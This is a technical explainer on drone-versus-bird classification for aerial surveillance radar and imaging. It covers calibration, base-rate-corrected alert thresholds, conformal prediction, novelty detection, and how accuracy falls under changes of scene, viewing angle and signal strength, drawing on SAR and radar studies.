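Motion data can help classify an object that is only a few pixels across in a camera image. In *Improving visual differentiation of drones and birds in aerial surveillance*, Luesutthiviboon, de Croon and colleagues (2026) added speed, acceleration, turning and the straightness of the path to an infrared image classifier. Accuracy on single frames rose by up to 22% for small, fast-moving objects, for which the images were least informative, but the classifier labelled only 4% more of all trajectories correctly.

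### Why the published accuracies cannot be ranked

Some older radar studies already reported accuracies above 90%, according to *A Multiclass Acoustic Dataset and Interactive Tool for Analyzing Drone Signatures* (2025). One distinguished a helicopter, a quadcopter and an artificial bird, and another collected part of its data in an echo-free chamber. Many newer studies rely on simulation. In *AirGuard*, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a drone-and-bird classifier on 237,600 simulated samples, and *Networked ISAC Enabled Target Recognition Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) started from 240,000 noise-free simulated echoes.

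Even among studies with real radar data, the same accuracy percentage can mean very different things. The last column below gives the accuracy of a program that always picks the more common class.

| Study | Evidence per decision | Accuracy | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues, decision tree | 5 seconds of track | 83% | 75% |
| White and colleagues, AlexNet | 5.5-second image | 89% | 50% |
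| Jiang and colleagues, hybrid model | About 10 seconds of track | 89% | 80% |
| Jiang and colleagues, hybrid model | About a minute of track | 98% | 80% |

White and colleagues' network and the hybrid model both scored 89%, but the scores are not equivalent. The network recognised about 91% of drone images, while the hybrid model missed 44% of drone segments and got much of its score by correctly classifying the many birds in the data. In the same ten-second test, a plain LSTM scored 80% without recognising any drones.

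The tests also differ in distance, drone size, radar and choice of birds, any of which can affect the results more than the choice of model. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of counter-drone methods, lists one camera-based detector whose average precision was 0.97 on one public data set and 0.50 on another. Accuracy also varies with the random values from which training starts, ranging from 88.6% to 91.1% when White and colleagues trained the same network nine times. A buyer choosing between two classifiers should run both on the same recordings from their own site, with thresholds set to give the same number of false alarms per hour, and compare how many drones each finds and how soon.

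## Turning scores into alerts

At a site where drones are rare, a track that scores 0.99 for "drone" may have less than a 3% probability of being a drone. One reason is that classifiers are often overconfident, so even in test data fewer than 99% of the tracks with that score are drones. The other is that test data usually contain a far larger share of drones than the site does. Engineers can correct for both, and should do so before they choose the score at which the system alerts.

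### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the tracks to which it gives a score of c, the share that really are drones is also c:

$$P(\text{drone} \mid \text{score} = c) = c$$

As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out, this is a property of groups of predictions and says nothing about any single one.

To measure it, engineers sort labelled test tracks into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of drones. Suppose 200 tracks score above 0.95, with an average of 0.98, and 176 of them are drones. The share is 88%, so the classifier is overconfident by ten percentage points in that bin. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all the bins:

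$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

Here n_b is the number of tracks in bin b, N is the total number of tracks, a_b is the share of tracks in the bin that are drones, and c_b is their average score. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that nearly empty bins hardly affect the result, and favors bins with equal numbers of samples.

On a surveillance radar, alerts come from score bins that contain very few tracks. If 7,980 of 8,000 tracks correctly score close to zero, and the other 20 score 0.9 but only two are drones, the expected calibration error is just 0.002. Bins with equal numbers of tracks would mix those 20 with hundreds of others. A buyer should ask how well calibrated the classifier is on the tracks that score high enough to alert.

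### Temperature scaling

The simplest common correction is temperature scaling, which adjusts every score with a single number T. For a drone score s, it has three steps:

1. Convert the score to log-odds, ln(s/(1−s)). A score of 0.99 becomes 4.6.
2. Divide by T. If T is 2, the result is 2.3.
3. Convert back with 1/(1+e^(−x)), where x is the result of step 2. The corrected score is 0.91.

Engineers choose T by trying different values on labelled tracks that the model did not train on and keeping the one with the smallest average penalty. The penalty for each track is minus the logarithm of the score given to its correct class, so a confident error raises the average much more than an uncertain one. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of image analysis, the best values were 1.19 and 1.35, which would lower a score of 0.99 to about 0.98 and 0.97.

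Temperature scaling leaves the order of the tracks unchanged, so it can't help the classifier catch more drones for the same number of false alarms. It only makes the scores better suited to the calculations below. It also can't restore information lost to rounding. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a model that rounds its scores to two decimals and, in about three quarters of its answers, gives one option exactly 1.00, a score that no value of T changes.

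Correcting a radar classifier's scores can require fitting more than one number. *Calibration of Cognitive Classification Systems for Radar Networks for Increased Reliability* (Svenningsson, Kruse and colleagues, 2022) compares two correction methods on a system that used five radars to tell whether a person was walking or standing still. Logistic calibration fits a slope and an offset, while isotonic regression can fit any step function that never decreases. The original scores were overconfident, and isotonic regression corrected them better because the errors did not follow the S-shaped curve that logistic calibration assumes. Because it is more flexible, isotonic regression needs more labelled data, which may be a problem at a site with few recorded drone flights.

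### Correcting for the base rate

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on equal numbers of drones and birds. A score of 0.99 then means that such scores are 99 times as common among drones as among birds, since 0.99/0.01 = 99. This number is the likelihood ratio. At a site with one drone for every 4,000 other tracks, the odds that the track is a drone are

$$\frac{1}{4000} \times 99 = 0.0248$$

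and the probability is 0.0248/1.0248, or about 2.4%.

If the training data did not contain equal numbers of drones and birds, engineers must first divide the odds implied by the score by the training odds. With three drones for every bird in the training data, a score of 0.99 gives a likelihood ratio of 33 and a probability of 0.8% at the same site.

At such a site, small differences between high scores matter a great deal:

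| Score on balanced data | Likelihood ratio | Probability at 1 drone per 4,000 other tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 10 | 0.25% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2.4% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 20% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 71% |

A display that rounds to two decimals would show the last two rows as 1.00. The highest scores are also the hardest to check. On balanced data, only one in 10,000 tracks that score 0.9999 should be harmless, so checking that rate takes tens of thousands of labelled tracks with that score, far more than the drone trials described earlier produced.

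The correction assumes that the site's harmless tracks resemble those in the training data. If the model was trained on pigeon tracks and the site has gulls, the likelihood ratio may be wrong. The base rate is uncertain too, because operators rarely learn about the drones they missed. If the true rate is one in 40,000, the 2.4% becomes about 0.25%.

### What a second and third look add

By the earlier multiplication rule, three independent looks with a likelihood ratio of 99 each would raise the probability from 2.4% to 99.6%. But successive looks at one track are not fully independent, because they share the same weather, viewing angle and background. A gull gliding on stiff wings that resembles a drone now will probably still resemble one a quarter of a second later.

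A simple model shows how much this matters. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then n looks are worth only

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three looks are worth 1.5. The combined likelihood ratio is then 99^1.5, about 985, and the probability is 20%. With a correlation of 0.8 it is only 5%.

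Svenningsson and colleagues simulated the same problem with up to 50 sensors observing one object. A single sensor was right about 64% of the time, and the system added sensors until its estimated accuracy reached 75%. The uncalibrated version treated correlated sensors as independent, so it stopped too early and fell short of the target. The calibrated versions used more sensors, but once the correlation exceeded 0.3, even all 50 were not enough, because by the formula 50 sensors at that correlation are worth about three independent ones.

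Repeated looks at a target add more information when they differ from one another. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that protects birds of prey at wind turbines. Even in difficult cases, the system could predict the species with more than 99% accuracy within three to four seconds, as the bird's posture changed along its path. A radar tracking a drone that flies straight toward it gets much less varied looks.

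### Choosing the threshold

Let p be the corrected probability that a track is a drone. If the system alerts, the expected cost is (1−p) times the cost of a false alarm, C_FA. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss, C_M. Alerting is cheaper when

$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_{FA} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}$$

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. A track with a 2.4% probability is well above it.

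Ahmad and colleagues mention two common decision rules, choosing the most probable class and requiring a score above a fixed level such as 0.9. Each rule implies a ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss, whether or not anyone chose it. If the scores were true probabilities at the site, a threshold of 0.9 would imply that a false alarm was nine times as bad as a miss. If the scores come from a model trained on balanced data and the site has one drone per 4,000 other tracks, the same threshold implies that a miss is about 440 times as bad as a false alarm.

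A threshold of 0.2% can produce more alerts than the crew can review. At the same site, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 8, or a score of 0.89 on balanced data. Scores above that level are at least eight times as common among drones as among harmless tracks, but up to an eighth of harmless tracks could also score that high. With 8,000 harmless tracks an hour, that would mean as many as 1,000 false alarms. Even if only 2% of harmless tracks scored that high, the crew would get 160 false alarms an hour, which would take 80 minutes to check at 30 seconds each.

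The formula fails here because it treats every false alarm as equally harmful. The first one in a quiet hour takes 30 seconds of someone's time, but the 150th may delay the check on a real drone until it is too late. The harm assigned to a false alarm should therefore rise with the length of the queue, which also raises the threshold. A simpler approach is to rank the tracks by probability and review as many as the crew can handle. The formula should also count only the part of a miss's harm that an alert would prevent. If an alert would prevent half of it, the threshold doubles to 0.4%.

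### How long to wait

Ahmad and colleagues' experimental classifier classified drones correctly in 83% of updates, but it recognised 98% of the drones at some point during their flights. Waiting for more updates therefore catches drones that a single update would miss. The extra updates can also add false alarms, so the system can require several updates to agree before raising an alert.

The table compares three rules for turning scores into alerts, using a hypothetical classifier that updates every 0.27 seconds. The classifier flags 80% of updates from a nearby drone, 40% from a faint one and 1% from a harmless object, and its errors are independent from one update to the next. If a single flagged update triggered an alert, 89% of harmless tracks lasting a minute would trigger one. Under each rule in the table, a radar with 8,000 such tracks an hour would have about one false alarm every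 two to three days.

| Rule | Average delay, nearby drone | Average delay, faint drone |
|---|---|---|
| Four flagged updates in a row | 1.9 s | 17 s |
| Moving average: at least 30% of the last 20 updates flagged | 2.0 s | 4 s |
| Sequential test | 1.5 s | 5 s |

The sequential test keeps a running total. A flagged update adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ln(80/1) = 4.4, and an unflagged one subtracts 1.6. The system alerts when the total reaches the amount that four flagged updates in a row would add. The total can't fall below zero, so a long stretch without rotor echoes doesn't count against a drone whose rotors become visible later.

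Requiring successive hits is a poor choice for faint drones because one unflagged update restarts the count. The moving average tolerates gaps, but a longer window makes it slower to respond when the evidence changes. The sequential test is fastest for the nearby drone because its weights suit that drone. It is slower than the moving average for the faint drone because an unflagged update is weaker evidence in that case than the weights imply.

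All three rules depend on the errors being independent. A roof fan that the classifier flags in 80% of updates would trigger all three within about two seconds, so the rules remove brief errors but not persistent ones.

Recent radar classifiers give updates different weights. *Fast UAV Classification Based on Radar Trajectory Sequences* (2025) describes a network that learns how quickly to discount older updates. Li, Rosamilia and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Trustworthy Inference for UAV/Bird Classification Under Track Data Imprecision*, classify short segments of track and then combine the results over several time windows. Both methods use Dempster-Shafer theory, which can leave evidence from an ambiguous update unassigned instead of counting it towards drone or bird. Both outperformed earlier methods on real radar tracks.

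### "Unknown" as a third answer

A classifier whose only outputs are "drone" and "bird" will label a balloon as one or the other. Adding a third output, "unknown", lets the system pass such a track to a camera or a person.

**Rejection by confidence** sends uncertain tracks for review. Suppose a camera check carries a penalty of 1, a needless airspace closure 50 and a missed drone 500, and that the check always gives the right answer. If the probabilities are accurate, the average penalty is lowest when tracks with less than a 0.2% probability of being a drone are ignored, those above 98% trigger an immediate closure, and those in between are checked.

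A classifier's scores may be badly wrong for an unfamiliar object. *Target Detection on Hyperspectral Images* (2023) describes a predicted probability of 0.99 as the model's best guess if forced to predict, which is not a reason to trust the prediction. Çayli, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Acoustic-Based Drone Detection and Localization under Adverse Noise Conditions*, found that their drone-sound models tended to remain highly confident even when the recording contained only noise.

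**Distance-based novelty detection** measures how far an object lies from the training examples. A network turns each track or image into a list of numbers z, and the software finds the distance to the nearest class average μ_c:

$$d = \min_c \lVert z - \mu_c \rVert$$

If d exceeds a limit, the output is "unknown". This assumes that new objects lie far from familiar ones in the network's feature space, which is not always true. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) removed one of three ship types from the training data and tested whether different scores could detect it. The table shows how often a ship of the removed type received a higher "unknown" score than a ship of a familiar type; guessing would give 50%.

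| Data set | Removed type | Low confidence | Distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 63% | 60% |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42% | 66% |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 43% | 88% |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 46% | 58% |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75% | 83% |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58% | 48% |

Distance did better in four of the six cases, but its result for tankers ranged from 88% on one data set to 48% on the other. Where confidence scored below 50%, the network usually gave higher confidence to the unfamiliar ships than to the familiar ones. A third method, which randomly switches off parts of the network's final layers and measures how much the answer varies, stayed close to 50% throughout. These figures also overstate likely performance in use, because each is the best result from six networks, and a site could not know in advance which would suit an unknown ship. Distance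 was much less useful for finding cases where the network confused one familiar type with another, so it can't replace calibrated confidence.

Sometimes the recording conditions are a better warning than the score. Shaya's network mistook vehicles for better-documented ones when it had no training images of them at a similar angle. Because a SAR system records the angle of each image, Shaya suggests sending the image to an analyst when a candidate vehicle has no reference image at a similar angle. This rule requires no change to the network, but it can't detect a vehicle that is missing from the reference library.

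**Conformal prediction** returns a set of possible classes instead of one. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering it in the 1990s. In the usual version, engineers set aside labelled tracks for calibration and calculate how poorly each one fits its true class, for example as 1 minus that class's score. With 999 tracks and a target of including the true class 95% of the time, they take the 950th smallest value as the limit. For a new track, the set includes every class that fits at least that well. A set with both "drone" and "bird" means the evidence is ambiguous. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) treats an empty set as a sign of an outlier. That works better with a measure of distance from each class than with ordinary scores, which must add up to 1 even when an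 object resembles none of the classes.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true class at least 95% of the time. This holds for any classifier, but only on average, so where drones are rare, a system that always answered "not a drone" would meet the target while missing every drone. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) describes the remedy of setting a separate limit for each class. A 95% guarantee for drones then needs at least 19 drone examples in the calibration set. With 99, actual coverage would still typically vary by about two percentage points from one calibration set to another.

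The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new track could swap places with any track in the calibration set without changing the statistics. A new season or type of drone can break this assumption, and so can a change in the base rate, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows with medical images. Many tracks from one flight don't count as separate examples either, so the unit for a drone radar should be the flight. *Physics-Informed Learning for Robust Acoustic Localization with Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) handles a similar problem by treating each location, not each detection, as the unit.

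The average can hide failures on the objects that need review. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a mixture of 90% ordinary and 10% altered photographs. Standard conformal prediction reached its 90% target overall but fell short on the images for which the model was least reliable.

Conformal prediction can also set the threshold for novelty detection, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) does for robots. This caps the share of familiar objects flagged as unfamiliar but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar ones the system will catch. With a cap of 1%, a radar with 8,000 familiar tracks an hour could flag 80 of them. Lowering the cap to one false flag an hour would take at least 7,999 calibration tracks.

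Some commercial systems already display signals they cannot identify. Military Aerospace's *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* describes RfAI-3, DroneShield's radio-detection software. When a signal matches nothing in its library, the software shows it to the operator with a confidence assessment and stores its pattern for comparison with later signals. According to the article, the signal may come from equipment unrelated to drones. A later match would therefore show that a similar signal has returned, but not what is producing it.

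## Why accuracy falls in new conditions

Calibration, alert thresholds and conformal guarantees all assume that new tracks resemble the recorded ones. When the site, season, viewing angle or type of target differs from the training data, that assumption fails and accuracy can drop sharply. Engineers call the difference distribution shift. If x is the measurement and y is the object's class, the probability of each combination is

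$$P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The earlier odds calculation can correct for a change in P(y), the base rate. A change in P(x|y), which describes how each class appears in the sensor data, has no simple correction because the training data contain no examples of the new appearance. The most detailed public measurements come from SAR images of parked vehicles, which differ in several ways from drone-radar tracks.

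### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Training rewards any cue that separates the classes, even one that isn't part of the target. If each type of vehicle was recorded on its own patch of field, the ground identifies the type as well as the vehicle does. Such a cue, called a shortcut, can cause errors when the scene changes. Suppose a vehicle's own echo makes type A four times as likely as type B, and the ground around it makes type A 20 times as likely. The combined odds are 80 to 1. If the same vehicle moves to ground that resembles type B's patch, the odds become 4 to 20, and the network gives type A a probability of only 17%, compared with 80% from the echo alone.

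Shaya tested for this by training separate networks on different parts of each image. Blanking out a square over the vehicle left only the background, and blanking out everything else left only the vehicle and the ground right beside it. The square was the same size for every image in a test, so it couldn't reveal the vehicle's size. On ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles sit off-centre, another network received only the square's position, to check whether that alone could reveal the vehicle type. The architecture was ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on photographs, and each figure below is an average of three training runs.

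| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square | – | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the remaining background was a frame just 16 pixels wide. A smaller square left more of the ground visible but raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the cue is not confined to the ground right beside the vehicle. Researchers have known about this weakness since 2004.

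The background-only result measures how much the background reveals, not how much an ordinary network relies on it. Shaya cites an earlier MSTAR study by Belloni and colleagues that tested a classifier trained on whole images. Removing the background cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as removing the vehicle, which cut it to 27%. Some of the drop may have occurred because its training data contained no partly blanked images. Shaya avoided this problem by using the same blanking in training and testing.

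The 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR is harder to interpret. Most test images in its random split probably have a near-copy in the training set, so a network can match the exact patch of ground. Part of the vehicle's shadow may also remain visible, because a truck three metres high casts an 11-metre shadow when the radar looks down at 15°, and the blanked square is only about 10 to 12 metres wide. That shadow could help the network identify the vehicle, since another study that Shaya cites reached 77% accuracy on MSTAR from the shadow alone.

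### From open ground to city and woodland

The official split keeps training and test scenes separate, so the scene test avoids near-copies of the training images. Shaya trained a network on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested it on images from a city, a factory and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, with gains in all three, so the background had caused some of the errors.

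This gain may understate the damage, because a typical vehicle's bounding box covers only about a third of the square that remained visible. Even so, most of the loss has other causes, since the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the vehicle and nearby ground still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings and roadside trees can hide a vehicle from the radar, and how nearby trees add reflections. The comparison also exaggerates the fall somewhat, because the held-out images from the training scenes were chosen at random and probably had near-copies in the training set.

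Liu and colleagues tested ten methods on ATRNet-STAR, changing one condition at a time. The table gives their results for ConvNeXt, SARATR-X (a network pretrained on SAR images) and the best method in each test.

| Difference between training and test images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| New scenes | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |
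| New depression angles | 43.1% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| New azimuths | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| New radar band | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| New polarisations | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Changes of scene and angle reduced accuracy far more than changes to the radar signal did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the tests with a new band or polarisation used the same scenes for training and testing, so a network could still rely on the background.

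Shaya's ConvNeXt scored 22.8% on the new scenes, while Liu and colleagues' version scored 16.5%. The six-point gap between two networks of the same type suggests that training details matter a good deal when the scene changes. The gain from removing the background is more reliable, because Shaya trained the versions with and without the background in the same way.

Milligan reports a similar drop in accuracy, from 93% on MSTAR to 41% on what the paper calls ATRNet-STAR, but this is weak evidence because it is unclear what the 41% measures. ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian vehicles, yet Milligan's results for it list military ones such as the T-72 tank. Four of the ten types in the second test do not appear in the MSTAR results, although the paper says it tested the same network on both.

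### A gap in viewing angle

A vehicle's radar image also changes with the depression angle. On flat ground, an object of height h casts a shadow of length s when the radar looks down at angle θ. Its top is also closer to the radar than its base, so it appears shifted towards the radar by a distance l, an effect called layover:

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}, \qquad l = h\tan\theta$$

As the radar's depression angle increases from 15° to 60°, the shadow of a truck three metres high shrinks from 11.2 to 1.7 metres, and its layover grows from 0.8 to 5.2 metres.

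Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles and tested each network at the remaining angles. Each network was trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, however many angles they came from. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Accuracy varied widely around these averages, as the results for networks trained at a single angle show. The figures in italics are for held-out images at the training angle.

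| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | *88%* | 55% | 41% | 22% |
| 30° | 59% | *88%* | 71% | 30% |
| 45° | 47% | 72% | *89%* | 42% |
| 60° | 30% | 39% | 50% | *83%* |

Classifiers trained on images from other angles had the most trouble recognising images taken at 60°. Shaya suggests this is because shadows, layover and the main reflections all change fastest when the radar looks down steeply, though nobody has tested this. Layover does change fastest at steep angles, but shadows shorten most between 15° and 30°, so they can't explain the pattern.

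More training images from one angle seem to improve accuracy at another only when the two angles are close. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on about 600 images per type at 15°, more than twice as many as Shaya used. Their network scored nine points higher than Shaya's at 30° and four points higher at 45°, but no higher at 60°.

Shaya's experiments used only the strength of the echoes, although SAR also records their phase. The available angles were 15° apart, so the effect of a five-degree gap on accuracy is unknown. Most of the experiments included only two modern networks, each trained with one procedure.

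### When other vehicles have better references

A military reference library is likely to have images of some vehicles at every angle and of others at only a few. To imitate this, Shaya divided the 40 types into four groups of ten. In each of four runs, a different group had training images at a single angle, while the other 30 types had the same number of images split between that angle and the test angle.

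| Training angle and test angle | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types when the other 30 had them | Accuracy on those 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

In the last row, the network misclassified 91% of the images of missing types. It assigned 89.5% of all images of those types to one of the 30 better-documented types, so about 98% of these errors named a better-documented vehicle. Random errors would have done so 77% of the time. Shaya attributes this to another shortcut. Only those 30 types appeared at 60° in the training data, so the network learned to treat the look of a steep image as evidence for them.

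An analyst who checked the system at that angle on the documented vehicles would find it right more than two thirds of the time and would see no sign that it was nearly always wrong about the others. Shaya calls the errors confident identifications, but the study reports only which type the network chose, not its scores. A rule that rejects low-confidence identifications might therefore catch some of these errors.

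### Weaker echoes on a drone radar

The ground behind a flying drone keeps changing, and Doppler processing removes much of the stationary clutter, so background shortcuts may matter less than they do in SAR images. A more immediate problem is that a classifier trained on strong echoes may depend on rotor lines, which fade at long range.

Dale, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *SNR-dependent drone classification using convolutional neural networks*, measured how noise affects classification using 966 Gamekeeper radar spectrograms, half of birds and half of a DJI Inspire 1 drone. They trained AlexNet on strong echoes and added increasing artificial noise to the test images. A 12-decibel loss of signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to doubling the distance to the target, and a 24-decibel loss to quadrupling it.

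| Loss of signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| 12 decibels | 95.5% |
| 24 decibels | 81.3% |

Noise affected the network's classification of drones more than its classification of birds, and with more noise it misclassified almost half of the drones. The first-layer filters that responded most strongly pick out rotor lines, and their response weakened as the noise increased.

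The weaker spectrograms still contained useful evidence. When Dale and colleagues trained and tested a network at the same noise level, accuracy at the 24-decibel loss was only 3.4 percentage points lower than with strong echoes. The original network had lost nearly 18 points, so about 14 of those came from the mismatch between training and test data. The two networks with the most layers, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, performed worst under this mismatch. Their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, perhaps because they had fitted a small data set too closely.

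Artificial noise does not reproduce everything that happens at long range, where the radar's beams cover a wider area and one cell may contain several birds and more clutter. Ahmad and colleagues used data from real flights, more than half of them beyond three kilometres. Their experimental classifier recognised drones much less often as the signal-to-noise ratio fell, even though it also used motion. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Robust Classification of Drones* (2022) also tested a network on real weak echoes, and concluded that the signal's strength relative to the background limits both the range and the size of drone that a radar can classify reliably.

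Sonar networks have similar weaknesses. In *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks*, Gerg and Monga (2022) studied synthetic aperture sonar, which builds images from sound much as SAR does from radio waves. They altered real images, added a common focusing error, and inserted real targets into real backgrounds that the networks had not been trained on. All three changes could cause the networks to make errors, although people found the resulting images easy to interpret. As with the weak drone echoes, the networks failed to use evidence that was still present. Many relied almost entirely on coarse patterns and used little fine detail, which Gerg and Monga suggest may be why a change to a sonar system sometimes requires retraining the whole network.

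### New sites, seasons and drones

ATRNet-STAR's scene test uses many known objects recorded in both familiar and unfamiliar surroundings, and drone radar has no public equivalent. Rahman and Robertson report a smaller fall in accuracy on new data in *Classification of drones and birds using convolutional neural networks*. Their four-class network scored 99.6% in validation and 94.4% on unseen data, while a second network, based on GoogLeNet, scored about 99% on both. These results depend heavily on how much the unseen data differ from the training data.

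A radar team could adapt Shaya's background test to its own recordings. For every labelled drone and bird, it would take the signal from a nearby empty cell and train a classifier on those signals alone. If that classifier could separate the drone flights from the bird flights, the recordings would contain a shortcut, such as interference on the days when the team flew its drones. The team could also train a classifier on only each track's position, to check whether the drones flew in a different part of the sky from the birds.

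Bird migration can change both the number of harmless tracks and the kinds of birds that produce them. Suppose migration adds 4,000 birds an hour to the earlier example of 8,000 harmless tracks and eight false alarms. If the classifier flags the birds at the usual rate of 0.1%, the total rises to 12 false alarms. If they belong to a large gliding species that was missing from the training data and the classifier flags 1% of them, the total rises to 48. Correcting the base rate would not fix the errors caused by the unfamiliar species. Raising the alert threshold during migration, as Ahmad and colleagues propose, might help, but they did not measure by how much. A site therefore needs recordings from its own migration season.

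A classifier can miss an unfamiliar drone that lacks the features it relies on. Dale and colleagues tested only one model of drone and expect one with weaker rotor echoes to need a stronger body echo to be classified reliably. If a drone's rotor echo were five decibels weaker than the tested model's, its rotor lines would disappear at about three quarters of the distance. A drone without exposed rotors might never produce these lines.

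In *Deep learning for radar classification of drones*, Dale (2023) tested a network on unfamiliar drone models and clutter, and also trained networks to identify the drone model. The F1 score was 0.97 for telling fixed wings from rotors but 0.67 for identifying which of nine models a drone was. A site that needs only the label "drone" may therefore do better to train on broad groups, since a new quadcopter has more in common with quadcopters as a group than with any one model. The closest evidence on missing training data is White and colleagues' simulation trial, in which the network missed more drones when simulated images replaced the real images of two drone models.

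### What the remedies recovered

Some remedies have measured results, though from different data sets and levels of difficulty. The last two columns give accuracy in the new conditions.

| Remedy | New condition | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the vehicle and nearby ground (Shaya) | New scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% |
| Pretrain on SAR images (Liu and colleagues) | New scenes | 15.8% | 19.5% |
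| Pretrain on SAR images (Liu and colleagues) | New depression angles | 31.4% | 39.9% |
| Move half the training images from 15° to 30° (Shaya) | Test at 45° | 41.0% | 63.9% |
| Move half the training images from 15° to the test angle (Shaya) | Test at 60° | 22.4% | 68.6% |
| Add noise to the training data (Dale and colleagues) | Echo 24 decibels weaker | 81.3% | 92.4% |

**Removing the background** recovered eight of the 74 percentage points lost in the new scenes but lowered accuracy on the random split from 90.8% to 87.3%. Shaya took the vehicles' positions from the data set's labels. In real use, software would have to find each vehicle first, and its mistakes would add to the errors. HDANet, the best method in Liu and colleagues' scene test, learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings as an extra task during training. It reached 33.6% accuracy in that test but scored seven points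 below ConvNeXt on the random split.

**Swapping backgrounds** during training should make the ground useless as a cue. There is good evidence that classifiers rely on it. Shaya cites a study by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50% and 60% when they swapped the backgrounds in the test images. Shaya did not test the remedy on ATRNet-STAR. Pasting a truck into a city image also would not reproduce a building's shadow across the truck or the extra reflections from a nearby wall, which probably cause much of the loss of accuracy in cities.

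**Pretraining on SAR images** helped least when the scene changed, which was where accuracy fell most. SARATR-X has the same design as HiViT, another network in Liu and colleagues' tests, so comparing the two gives a fair idea of what the pretraining contributed. It added almost 19 points when the radar band changed but fewer than four when the scene did. Shaya found that SARATR-X also got more information from the background than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR, against 73.3% for ConvNeXt, and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, against 63.3%. The two networks were almost equal on whole images from both data sets, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. It may be because SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of SAR images, most of which may show ground, but Shaya did not test this.

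Broader data helps if it brings the training conditions closer to those in use. Replacing half the 15° training images with 30° ones raised accuracy at 45° by 23 points, but a network trained only at 30° did better, with 71.0%. Because the total number of images was fixed, including angles further from 45° left fewer images at 30°. Shaya did not test whether a much larger collection would remove this trade-off. A team that can afford only a few more flights should probably first collect the missing data closest to the conditions it expects.

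**Adding noise** to the training images recovered about 11 of the 18 points lost at the lowest signal level. Using an equal share of every noise level worked less well than a mixture in which 57% of the images had been degraded by 12 decibels. Dale and colleagues chose that mixture by its performance on test data, so the resulting 92.4% accuracy may be optimistic. It is also far too low to meet an error budget. The test had equal numbers of drones and birds, and the network mistook at most 7.6% of drone images for birds, so it must have mistaken at least 7.6% of bird images for drones at the lowest signal level. If it classified 1,000 distant birds an hour, once each, that rate would produce at least 76 false alarms an hour. An alternative is to train several networks and choose between them according to the track. Dale's thesis reports that this reduced false positives at low signal-to-noise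 ratios while still recognising most drones.

**Adapting on site** means retraining with data from the place where the classifier will work. Shaya's partial libraries suggest that this can improve accuracy on some types and reduce it on others. When only some types had images at the test angle, with 115 for each, accuracy on those types rose to 68.6%, the largest gain in the table, but accuracy on the other types fell to 9.0%.

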